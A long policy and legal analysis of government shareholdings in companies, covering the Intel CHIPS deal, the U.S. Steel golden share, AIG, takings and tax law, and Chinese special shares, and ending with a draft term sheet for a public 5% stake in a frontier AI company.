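Trump has boasted that he paid nothing for the Intel shares. That is nearly true for the Treasury, because the previous administration had already awarded the money. The cost to Intel's shareholders depends on how likely the company was to receive the grants anyway. If that was certain, they gave up $10.7 billion of stock for nothing. But Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio factory, and according to Lawfare, it is plausible that the company could not have met its commitments, in which case the government could have tried to reclaim money. If Intel had an even chance of collecting the remaining $8.87 billion, the deal raised its expected receipts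 by about $4.4 billion, less than half of what the shares were worth.

The Commerce Department also released Intel from many of its obligations. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing lists the conditions removed, including construction milestones and a requirement to share unusually large profits from the factories with the government. Intel still faced limits on using the money for dividends and buybacks and on expanding in certain foreign countries. The government gave up a claim on the profits of particular American factories in exchange for a claim on the whole company. As Lawfare points out, this fits badly with a law meant to get factories built.

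### The pledge, the warrants and the escrow

The Commerce Department must vote its Intel shares for the board's nominees and recommendations, but it may vote as it likes on proposals that would breach the agreement, make it hard for Intel to fulfil it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could matter a great deal, because many decisions could upset a President. The department could not sell any shares for the first year. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell those it has received, but only through broad public offerings.

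The government can exercise its warrants only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The warrants expire in August 2030. If Intel sold the foundry while its shares were at $62.54, their closing price on 1 December 2026, the government could buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each and make about $10 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore mainly deter a sale. An AI developer could face a similar penalty for selling its model weights or moving them abroad.

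The escrow terms are less sensible. If Intel has not received all the Secure Enclave money when its eligibility ends, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the remaining escrowed shares free and Intel cancels the rest. For each escrowed share, the government can therefore pay $20 and get a whole share, or withhold the money and get half a share. Paying leaves it better off only if the share price is above $40. At $24.80, the price when the parties signed, it would have made $4.80 a share by paying and $12.40 by withholding. The contract thus gave the government a financial reason not to fund a program it presumably wanted, although the rise in the share price has removed that reason for now.

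### The dispute over authority

The CHIPS Act authorizes "financial assistance" to chipmakers and does not mention equity. The Commerce Department relies on a clause that lets it enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" as necessary. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring the department to take warrants or shares from grant recipients, but the Senate never adopted their amendment. Its failure suggests Congress had grants and loans in mind, but does not show that Congress meant to forbid the department from taking shares.

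A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. The government would find it easier to defend the Intel deal on its own than as the model for the 41 deals that Cato counted. Intel warned investors that a court or another branch of government could find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable".

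Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing the company's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Law360's *Intel, Lutnick Face Investor Suit Over Government's 10% Stake* reports, and claims that the board gave in to extortion. Lawfare had predicted that lawsuits would be slow to come because companies that accept a deal rarely challenge it, but this one came from a shareholder. Paisner also alleges that the board's outside lawyers had a conflict of interest because they had promised the President free legal work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. Intel replies that the deal was legal, involved some negotiation, and made the grants available immediately. The case was still open in early December 2026.

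### What the stake is worth, and why the price rose

The Los Angeles Times values the stake at $27.1 billion, based on a price of $62.54 a share. This counts all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow, of which Intel released only about 24 million in the nine months to 26 September (Kasanmascheff, in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). Including the shares issued at the closing, the government now has about 299 million, worth $18.7 billion, for which it has paid $6.2 billion in grants. At the same share price, it would gain another $5.7 billion if it made the remaining Secure Enclave payments. Its total gain would then be about $18 billion, a third less than the $27 billion Bloomberg calculated in April. The whole package was worth $61.7 billion at the peak on 30 June, when the shares reached $142.35.

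The government's Intel shares are still worth about two and a half times what they were at the time of the deal, and the administration presents this as a win for taxpayers. It was a win, but the stake may not have caused the rise. Outlook Business' *Intel Raises $20 Bn In First Share Sale Since 1971 To Fund* reports that demand for Intel's processors grew because AI agents need them, and that Tesla signed up as a foundry customer. Data-center revenue in the third quarter was 78% higher than a year earlier, according to Intel (2026). SoftBank and Nvidia also invested in the company in 2025. All of this could have happened if the government had paid the grants without taking shares.

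By August, Intel's shares had outperformed AMD, Nvidia and the main index of chip companies for the year, so a general boom in chips cannot explain all of their rise. But Intel also had more to recover from than its rivals, and better products would raise its share price just as a helpful shareholder would.

The fall in Intel's share price is just as hard to attribute to the government, which held the same package before and after it. The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026) reports that the shares fell 28.58% on 30 October after Intel forecast weak fourth-quarter sales, which cut the value of the government's stake by about $12 billion.

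The stake could most plausibly have raised Intel's share price through presidential help. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarizes WIRED's reporting on the court papers, describes notes in which Shapiro told Intel that the administration could help it with customers. Trump later said that Apple would work with Intel, though neither company has confirmed it. If he won Apple's business for Intel, the taxpayers' gain came partly at the expense of the manufacturers that lost it. He could also have done this without the government owning shares, as his lobbying at Nvidia suggests.

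A better test would compare Intel's shares with its rivals' in the hours after the terms became public. Even that test couldn't separate the effect of government ownership from the effect of the government's money, because investors learned about both at the same time.

### Shares in exchange for a loan: the AIG case

In September 2008 the insurer AIG was days from bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and in return the government took 79.9% of the company's equity. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued on behalf of itself and other shareholders.

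The US Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Starr International v. United States* in 2015 that the government had acted illegally by taking equity in AIG as a condition of an emergency loan. The judge held that the Federal Reserve Act let the central bank lend in an emergency and charge interest, but did not let it demand ownership of the borrower. The equity was therefore an illegal exaction, meaning property that officials take without legal authority. He awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would probably have been worthless, so the shareholders, who kept a fifth of the company, had lost nothing. He also rejected a separate claim about a later reverse stock split.

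In 2017 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. The judges held that any injury from the deal was to AIG, so only AIG could sue over it, and AIG's board had decided not to. They upheld the ruling on the stock split. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

Starr therefore received nothing. The trial court found that it had suffered no economic loss, and the appeals court held that the claim was not Starr's to bring. No binding ruling settles whether a federal lender can demand equity that its statute doesn't mention. The appeal also shows that a board's consent protects the government well, because a shareholder who objects must usually either persuade a court to let him sue in the company's name or bring a claim against the directors, as Paisner does.

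The trial judge's reasoning on damages would help the government much less against a healthy company. If officials gave a failing AI developer an emergency loan in exchange for half its shares, a court could again find that the owners would otherwise have had nothing. But Anthropic or OpenAI would still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars without a particular permit, so if the government illegally obtained shares by threatening to refuse that permit, the owners' loss could be enormous.

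### Shares in exchange for a permit

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court has applied it to permits mainly in disputes over land. Officials can demand something from a landowner in return for a building permit only if the demand is clearly connected to the harm the building would do and roughly proportional to it. The same limits apply when officials refuse the permit because the owner rejects the demand. Courts have not settled whether this test also covers a demand for shares.

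If it did, the U.S. Steel share would have a good chance of passing, because the government wanted to stop a foreign owner from moving production abroad and the share lets it veto such moves. A demand for 5% of an AI company's stock in exchange for permission to release a model would be much less likely to pass, because owning the stock would not reduce the danger from a model that can, for example, help people design pathogens. A veto over later releases would at least be related to that danger.

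Two other Supreme Court cases suggest different answers. In 1984 the Court let the government require pesticide makers to submit secret test data as a condition of registering their products. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the raisins they had to hand over in order to sell the rest, which in one year made up 47% of their crop. The Court reasoned that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. A frontier model is arguably more like a pesticide than a raisin, but shares without special rights would do little to help the government regulate models, whereas test data do help it regulate pesticides.

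Export permits raise a further problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China, and later 25% for more advanced chips. Paisner has sued Nvidia's directors too, and the company's lawyers reply that Nvidia merely confirmed it would follow federal regulations. Taking shares might avoid the ban on export taxes more easily than taking a percentage of sales, but only if a court accepted that the company had offered them freely.

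### The constitutional objections to the Sanders tax

Sanders's bill, which would take half of each covered company's equity through a tax, would give the government legal authority to acquire the shares, but opponents say that Congress lacks the power to do this. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that the tax would violate the Takings Clause, since stock is private property and seizing half of it is "a pretty obvious case of confiscation". Writing for Cato, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) endorse his argument in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* and add that calling the transfer a tax doesn't change what it is.

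But calling it a tax changes the legal test. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that taxes are not takings, including in 2013 in one of the land permit cases. Nobody was compensated for income tax even in 1944, when the top rate was 94%. The Court allows an exception when a tax is so arbitrary that it is really a confiscation, but has almost never applied it. A defender of the bill can therefore reply that Congress could tax AI companies heavily in cash, and that taking the same value in shares is no more of a confiscation. Shares may even be easier for a company with little cash, which would not have to borrow or sell assets to pay.

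The raisin case is the best answer to this. The growers won because the government took raisins, even though it could have cost them as much by limiting their sales. A court could treat shares the same way. Congress could weaken the objection by letting companies pay in cash or shares of equal value, so that the shares became a means of payment. But companies with enough cash might then keep their shares, and the fund would get their money but none of the influence Sanders wants.

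A more serious obstacle may be the constitutional rule that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population. A state with a tenth of the people would have to bear a tenth of the tax, wherever the companies and their owners were. That would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in California. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on income from this rule, but a company's total equity isn't income. The bill's defenders would have to present it as a tax on running a large AI business. The Court accepted a similar argument for a corporate tax in 1911, but that tax was 1% of income. Taking half the equity, whatever the company earned that year, looks more like a tax on property. No court has ruled on a federal tax like this one.

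Huddleston and DeHaven also object to deals that companies enter voluntarily, arguing that an AI company cannot bargain on ordinary market terms with a government that controls its contracts, antitrust treatment and access to energy. The Intel papers support this argument. Congress could reduce the pressure by fixing the terms in a statute and having an independent valuer set the price, which would give officials less room for threats or promises.

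### Whether directors may give shares away

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law lets directors issue shares for cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation", and courts rarely second-guess an informed board with no conflict of interest. They do intervene against waste, an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would agree to it. Only a unanimous shareholder vote can approve a pure gift that amounts to waste.

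Delaware also lets companies donate to charity or for the public welfare, within reason. In a leading 1969 case, a court upheld a gift worth about half a million dollars and used the tax limit on charitable deductions, then 5% of a company's income, as a guide to what was reasonable. A gift of 5% of all OpenAI's equity would be vastly larger, and OpenAI has been losing money.

Its directors would have two better arguments. The first is that the company gains public goodwill and a calmer relationship with Washington, but this is hard to prove. If the government promises nothing in return, the directors will struggle to say what the company received, and if it promises a permit, the limits on permit conditions apply. The second is that OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. That gives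 them more discretion than Intel's directors had, though probably not enough to ignore a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

The legally safest gift would come from existing shareholders, because they can give away their shares without asking the board to issue new ones. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If they gave half of that to a public fund, the fund would own about 5% and the other shareholders would not be diluted.

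### How many shares, and what they cost

To give the state a 5% stake by issuing new shares, the company must issue slightly more than 5% of the number of existing shares, because the new shares also increase the total. If *N* is the number of existing shares, *x* the number of new ones and *s* the state's share of the enlarged company, then *x*/(*N* + *x*) = *s*, so *x* = *N*·*s*/(1 − *s*).

| State's share afterwards | New shares, as a percentage of the old total | Value if OpenAI gave them away at $852 billion |
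|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.26% | $42.6 billion |
| 10% | 11.1% | $85.2 billion |
| 50% | 100% | $426 billion |

A 5% gift of shares brings in no money, so the company's total value stays the same and each existing share loses 5% of its value. If the government instead paid full price for new shares amounting to 5% of OpenAI, it would pay $44.8 billion, raising the company's value by that amount to $896.8 billion. The existing owners would lose only a little voting power.

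The state's percentage falls whenever the company issues shares to others. If new investors receive 10% of the enlarged company in each of three later rounds, the state keeps nine tenths of its percentage each time, so a 5% stake falls to about 3.6% (5% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each round instead adds 10% to the existing number of shares, the stake falls to about 3.8%. A contract that mentions "a 10% issue" should specify whether the 10% is measured against the number of shares before or after the issue.

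Intel shows how quickly a stake can be diluted. It had 5,026 million shares outstanding in April 2026, and in August it sold new ones at $95 each (Intel, 2026). Including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, it sold about 242 million shares and raised $23 billion. The government's whole package is now about 8% of the company, down from 9.9%. The smaller percentage cost the government almost nothing, because investors paid nearly the full market price.

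### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised more than $107 billion. OpenAI is still private, so its $852 billion valuation is only what a group of investors agreed to in March.

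Once a company is listed, the government can buy its shares without its consent if Congress supplies the money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that at $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding. That implies about 13.3 billion shares. A 5% stake would be about 660 million shares, or about two-thirds of the number sold in the offering, and would cost $64 billion at the first day's closing price. Buying that many would push the price up. The government would also get little voting power for its money, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects four of the seven directors.

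A 5% stake can be measured against the shares outstanding or against the fully diluted count, which adds the shares that employees and lenders can still claim. Anthropic's fully diluted count was about 18 billion shares, worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 each. A holding of 5% of the shares outstanding would fall to about 3.7% once all those claims became shares. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) notes that the Intel contract's 9.9% was a percentage of the fully diluted count. A contract with an AI company should state its basis just as plainly.

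A company can give away shares more easily before it lists, when it can sometimes get every major owner to agree. Once listed, it cannot get unanimous consent from thousands of shareholders. Nasdaq also requires a shareholder vote before a company issues 20% or more of its stock below the market price, outside a public offering. This rule would apply to a voluntary transfer on the scale of the Sanders bill, but not to a 5% gift.

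A public listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of its shares to sue over how the directors balance profit and public purpose, but if the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion.

A listing also changes who pays for a gift of shares. If a company gives the state 5% before it goes public, new investors allow for this in the price they offer, so the founders, employees and early backers bear the cost. If it gives the shares afterwards, pension savers and index funds bear part of the cost. This is a reason to decide on any gift from OpenAI before it lists, and its president expects it to be ready for a listing in 2027.

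## Dividing the rights: dividends, votes, vetoes, board seats and information

A government that has agreed to take 5% of an AI company still has to settle what rights the stake carries, because the percentage alone is a poor guide. Suppose a company has 90 shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each, for a total of 100 shares and 190 votes. Every share receives the same dividend.

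| Holder | Shares | Part of the dividends | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10 with ten votes each | 10% | 52.6% |
| Government | 5 with one vote each | 5% | 2.6% |
| Other investors | 85 with one vote each | 85% | 44.7% |

The founders win every vote that needs a simple majority, however the government votes. Suppose the company also creates one golden share, which has no dividend or ordinary vote but lets its holder block any sale of the company, even one that the owners of the other 100 shares all want.

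Voting rules can also give a stake more power than its size suggests. In 2015 the French state held 15% of Renault, and a new law was about to double the votes of long-term shareholders, including the state. Renault's board asked shareholders to keep one vote per share. The government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily to almost 20% and blocked the proposal, as the free-market think tank R Street recounts. The proposal required two-thirds of the votes cast, so the state could block it with just over a third. If the owners of only 55% of the shares vote, a 20% stake carries 36% of the votes. France used ordinary shares and a statute rather than a golden share, although R Street calls the episode a "golden share trap".

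### What each right does, and how a company can get around it

The government can put its rights in the company's charter, which the company files with the state where it is incorporated, or in a contract. A contract is easier to change, but it binds only those who signed it, and a court may award money for a breach instead of reversing the breach. A charter also binds later shareholders, and a company generally has no power to act against it. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down a contract that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over most board decisions, because powers that broad belonged in the charter. Legislators changed the law within months to allow such contracts, but a charter is still the safer place for a public veto.

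**Dividends.** The charter states what each class of shares receives, but the board decides whether to pay a dividend. A board can also favour other owners, for example by buying back the founders' shares at a generous price. The government should therefore have the right to join any buyback and, if the founders sell control of the company, to sell its shares at the same price.

**Votes.** Shareholders vote mainly on electing directors, changing the charter and approving mergers. They don't vote on training runs, safety tests or model releases, so even a shareholder with a large block of votes could stop a dangerous release only by replacing the directors. A company can dilute existing shareholders' votes by issuing new shares with ten votes each. It can also avoid some votes by licensing its models to a buyer instead of selling the business.

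**Board seats.** A charter can let the holder of one class of shares elect a director. Only shareholders can elect directors, which is one reason for a government to hold a share instead of relying on vetoes in a contract. David Plotinsky, a former official quoted by S&P Global, called the U.S. Steel share "the hook to get the director". A director sees the board's papers and can question executives, but has only one vote, and the other directors can settle matters before the meeting. If the company is in a dispute with the government, they can also move the subject to a committee that excludes the government's director and withhold their legal advice from that director.

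**Information.** A shareholder in a Delaware company can demand records for a proper purpose, but since 2025 the law has largely limited this right to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. It probably wouldn't cover the raw results of testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. The government therefore needs a clause that names the tests it wants to see, though a company could avoid disclosure by not running a test or by testing a weaker version of the model. Access to results would also restrict when the government can sell. If a public fund learns that a listed company's next model has failed its tests, it cannot lawfully sell its shares until the news is public.

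**Vetoes.** Delaware courts read veto rights narrowly, so a veto covers only what its text lists. In *Benchmark Capital v. Vague* (2002), investors had a veto over new shares that would rank above their own. The company created the new shares through a merger with its own subsidiary, and the court refused to stop it because the veto did not clearly cover mergers.

### The veto list at U.S. Steel

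The lawyers who drafted U.S. Steel's charter in 2025 closed that gap. The charter forbids the company to do any of the listed things "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" without written consent, and treats whatever it does without consent as void. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the whole list:

| Subject | What needs consent | Exceptions and time limits |
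|---|---|---|
| Identity | Changing the company's name, leaving Pittsburgh, or moving its legal home outside the United States | None |
| Investment | Reducing, waiving or delaying the scheduled investments | The company must receive its permits promptly |
| Plants | Closing, idling or selling a production site | Temporary idling and emergencies; the veto ends in June 2027 for Granite City and June 2035 for other sites |
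| Trade cases | Departing from the government's recommendations | None |
| Acquisitions | Buying a significant American competitor of the company or its suppliers | None |
| Prices | Selling for six months at an average below 85% of a published index | None |
| Foreign aid | Taking direct financial help from Japan's government | Commercial loans from state lenders, and research in Japan |
| Pay | Cutting employees' base salaries | Ends in June 2030 |
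| Supplies | Significant changes in where the company gets raw materials and steel | Changes "intended to benefit the Corporation, its operations or customers" |
| The charter | Any amendment | Changes that the security agreement provides for |

Some of these clauses are much tighter than others. The price clause sets a limit that can be calculated. If the index averages $800 a ton, U.S. Steel needs consent for its own average price to fall below $680. The supply clause restricts almost nothing, because it exempts changes intended to benefit the company and managers can describe nearly any change that way. The pay clause covers only cuts in base salaries, though Techdirt calls it a veto over executive compensation.

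The veto on investment is also narrower than political claims suggest. It covers only the investment scheduled in the agreement, which Nippon Steel's *Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) puts at about $11 billion by 2028. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of "at least $28 billion", according to The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”*.

The charter names Donald Trump personally. While he is President, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter therefore doesn't give later presidents his authority directly, contrary to what Trump said, but they could dismiss the heads of both departments. In November 2025, Trump designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to use these powers.

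The government can also monitor the company. The board has at most nine directors, of whom the government appoints one and Nippon Steel up to eight. A committee of three independent directors checks whether the company is following the agreement and reports to both the board and the government. For an AI company, that committee may be the most useful part of the design, because the government can't use its veto on secret decisions it never learns about.

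### Whether anyone has used the U.S. Steel veto

In September 2025 U.S. Steel told 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there. Paoli reported that Lutnick called the company, which reversed its decision within days. The White House then said Lutnick had told the company that Trump would exercise his golden share (Associated Press, *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*). *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a commentary in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats this as the first use of the veto.

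U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denies that Trump vetoed anything (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June 2026 a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used its golden share in the first year. He answered "a little bit", but indicated that the government hadn't needed to because everyone had largely agreed (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

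These accounts are consistent if the company gave way before anyone formally refused consent, as probably happens with most vetoes. In that case, no official had to write down a reason, and the company had no decision to challenge in court. Lutnick described the normal procedure as a phone call. When a problem comes up, he said, Burritt can talk to him for a minute or to the President for 30 seconds.

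Burritt said in Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) that the share had not altered the company's strategy. Nippon's chairman, Eiji Hashimoto, said that the share had been his company's idea and left it "sufficient managerial freedom", Fortune (2025) reported. But both executives benefit from the administration's steel tariffs, so they have good reason to avoid criticizing the share. The outcome at Granite City doesn't settle the question either, because keeping the plant open may have cost little. Burritt says the company has since restarted a blast furnace there because demand rose. A better test will come if the company wants to close a plant while demand is falling.

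The share has also affected people who have no rights under it. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes how U.S. Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs negotiated new contracts with the United Steelworkers in the summer of 2026. The share gave the union some protection against jobs moving overseas, which it would normally have had to bargain for. Labour experts thought the union might win similar promises from Cleveland-Cliffs, which has no golden share. But they also expected U.S. Steel to be more careful about wages, because it needs the government's approval to change its investments if the economy weakens. The share also does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants in the United States, which had been one of the union's main fears.

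*Tools of Statecraft* defends the arrangement as more flexible than an ordinary security agreement. A traditional agreement forbids something outright, but a company can ask the holder of a golden share for permission and explain why circumstances have changed. Techdirt objects that the company now depends on one politician's personal approval. The same discretion that lets an official approve a sensible plant closure, which a fixed rule would have prevented, also lets the official grant approval in return for a favour.

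The legal route is hard to repeat at an AI company because the government could not use its power to review foreign takeovers to demand a share from OpenAI unless a foreign buyer or investor came forward.

### China's 1% stakes

China uses what it calls special management shares in media and internet companies. The Communist Party endorsed trying them in 2013, at first in state media businesses that were becoming commercial companies. State funds later took stakes of about 1% in private companies. These include the microblogging service Weibo, the video service Kuaishou and, reportedly, units of Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's parent, ByteDance (Fortune, 2025).

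The funds usually buy into the Chinese subsidiary that holds the company's operating licences, rather than the parent that foreign investors own. In April 2020, a fund linked to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Weibo's main Chinese operating company. The fund received one of three board seats and a veto over certain decisions about content and future fundraising. A year later, a state-backed company paid about 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It could also appoint one of three directors, and chose Wu Shugang, an official who had worked for the internet regulator.

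At those prices the state plainly wasn't investing for dividends. With a third of the seats on a subsidiary's board, it learns early what the company plans, and at Weibo it can veto some of those plans. ByteDance has said that the stake concerns its Chinese licences and has no bearing on TikTok abroad. Techdirt reports that TikTok says the stake applies only to the subsidiary behind Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. A 1% stake in a subsidiary gives the state no formal say over the parent, but the parent earns much of its money through that subsidiary and would be unwise to ignore the state's director.

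There is little evidence that the state has used these rights, because neither the companies nor the funds publish how the directors vote. The evidence that it doesn't need them is much stronger. In 2018, three years before the state took its stake in ByteDance, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke app, and its founder apologized publicly. In June 2020, two months after the Weibo purchase, the regulator used an official order, rather than its director on the board, to make Weibo suspend its list of trending topics for a week. The shares probably let officials influence decisions earlier and more quietly, but they would be less effective if the state couldn't also withdraw a company's licence.

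Russia has tried something closer to receivership. In 2019 the search company Yandex gave its golden share, which carries a veto, to a Public Interest Foundation that outsiders regarded as a proxy for the government. Fortune reports that the foundation could also temporarily replace Yandex's management, which is a kind of step-in right.

### British shares and the European limits

Britain's special share in BAE Systems has a nominal value of £1 and protects a few rules in the company's articles. No foreign investor may hold more than 15% of the votes, and the chief executive and most of the directors must be British. The government does not choose BAE's products or customers through the share. The government also has a similar share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce.

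The European Court of Justice has struck down many golden shares because they discouraged investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital. In 2002 it ruled against France's power to approve large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The court accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim, but found that investors had no way to know when the minister would refuse. On the same day it upheld Belgium's rights over its gas networks. Belgian ministers could only oppose decisions about listed strategic assets, had to act within short deadlines and give reasons, and could be overruled by a court. A year later the court ruled against Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA, rejecting the defence that the share was merely a matter of private company law.

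These rulings don't bind the United States, but the Belgian model is a good starting point for any public veto. By comparison, the U.S. Steel share lists the subjects it covers but not the acceptable reasons for refusing. A public veto over an American AI company would need to specify both.

### Who already controls the AI companies

| Company | Who controls it | What new ordinary shares would add |
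|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the business | Dividends, if any; no power to choose directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of the votes | A small minority of the votes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes in 2025 | A small minority of the votes, or none in the non-voting class |
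| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes and 13% of the shares in 2025 | A small minority of the votes |

The foundation's power over OpenAI does not depend on its percentage either. It held about 26% after the company's restructuring in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, but unlike Microsoft it can replace the board. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

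A public holder with 5% of the ordinary shares would therefore have almost no influence at any of the four. It would need special rights, which the people who now control each company would have to agree to, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta could refuse.

At OpenAI, a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California before they allowed its restructuring. The attorneys general could obtain those commitments without owning shares because they supervise charities. A public shareholder could ask for the committee's findings and a right to appeal when the committee approves a release. This would take less negotiation than a new veto over the whole company.

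### Whom a public director would serve

In Delaware, directors owe loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders as a whole, even if the government appointed them. A government appointee who voted against a profitable release only because the President disliked it would breach that duty. At OpenAI and Anthropic, whose directors must also weigh a public purpose, a vote against a dangerous release would be easier to defend. OpenAI went further by committing to the attorneys general that, on safety questions, the directors of its business must consider only its mission.

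Burritt told CBS News that U.S. Steel has "a fiduciary duty to national security" as well as to Nippon. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, and under ordinary company law he has no such duty to national security, though the company must obey its agreement with the government. Obeying it also serves Nippon's interests while everyone wants more steel, but not when a government order would lose Nippon money.

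The problem is worse when the director is a serving official. Nippon Steel's announcement described the government's director as independent, but Trump appointed David Shapiro of the Commerce Department for as long as he remains a government employee. Federal law generally bars officials without a waiver from working on government matters that affect the finances of a company on whose board they sit. An official who knew enough about AI to be a useful director would probably be working on those matters.

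Kalash suggests avoiding board seats or giving them to independent people with a narrow financial mandate. Such directors would suit a fund that worries about being cheated, but they would have no mandate to act on a dangerous test result. For security, a right to see test results and a short list of vetoes would be more useful than a board seat.

### A term sheet for a 5% stake

The following draft applies that conclusion. It separates the financial rights from the vetoes so that the government keeps its security rights even if the fund sells its shares.

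| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Shares | A public fund receives non-voting shares equal to 5% of the company, counting all shares that employees and lenders can still claim. They receive the same dividends, buyback offers and sale proceeds as ordinary shares, and become ordinary one-vote shares when the fund sells them. |
| Golden share | The government's AI testing agency receives one share with no dividend. It carries the consent rights below, and the agency cannot sell it. |
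| Votes and board | Neither holder votes on ordinary business or appoints a director. The company may not change either holder's rights without that holder's consent, whether by amendment, merger, transfer of assets or otherwise. |
| Safety tests | At least 30 days before releasing a covered model, the company gives the agency the full results of the cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy tests listed in a schedule, including results from versions without safeguards. A covered model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any model derived from it. |
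| Foreign sale | The company needs consent before a foreign buyer gains 15% of the votes, the right to appoint a director, or most of the AI business, including by exclusive licence. |
| Model weights | The company needs consent before storing a covered model's weights abroad or letting a foreign-controlled organization copy them. Data centers on an agreed list are exempt. |
| Dangerous release | The company needs consent before giving outsiders access to a covered model that scores above a threshold in the schedule. |
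| Decisions | The agency decides on releases within 20 working days and on other requests within 45. It may extend either deadline once, by 10 working days. If it does not answer, the company may proceed. It may refuse only for a listed security risk and in writing, and the company may appeal to a court. |
| Forbidden conditions | The agency may not ask for changes in a model's political content, or in the company's prices, customers, hiring or donations, in return for consent. |
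| Breach and expiry | Sales without consent are void. For unauthorized releases and transfers of weights, the company also pays 5% of its annual revenue. The consent rights end after seven years unless both sides renew them. |

### Testing the clauses

The clause denying the fund an ordinary vote is the clearest in the draft and causes no delay. It leaves less to argue about than Intel's contract, under which the government pledged to vote with the board, subject to exceptions. Its weakness is that the fund cannot help remove directors who waste the company's money. No wording of share rights will stop officials from telephoning the company, as they did at U.S. Steel and Nvidia.

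**Safety tests.** "All safety tests" would be too vague, because researchers run informal checks every day. A schedule of named tests would solve this, but the agency and the company would have to revise it regularly to keep it current. The 30 days match the government's voluntary process for examining frontier models. The clause should also specify whether the 30-day period restarts if the company alters a model on day 29. A sensible rule would restart it only if the alteration raises the model's score on a scheduled test. The test results could also leak to competitors or to an agency that wants to exploit them. Kalash proposes placing safety documents in escrow with an independent custodian, who releases them when agreed events occur. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but the agency might see a dangerous result too late.

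The foreign-sale clause needs to define "foreign" by who ultimately owns or directs the buyer, because an American investment fund may get most of its money from a Gulf state. The wait of 45 working days, about nine weeks, matters little in a sale that takes months. Political misuse is the greater danger. President Biden blocked Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel on security grounds, and Trump, who had opposed it as a candidate, allowed it after obtaining the golden share. A requirement for written reasons would have made them explain what the risk was and how the share reduced it, though they could still have disagreed.

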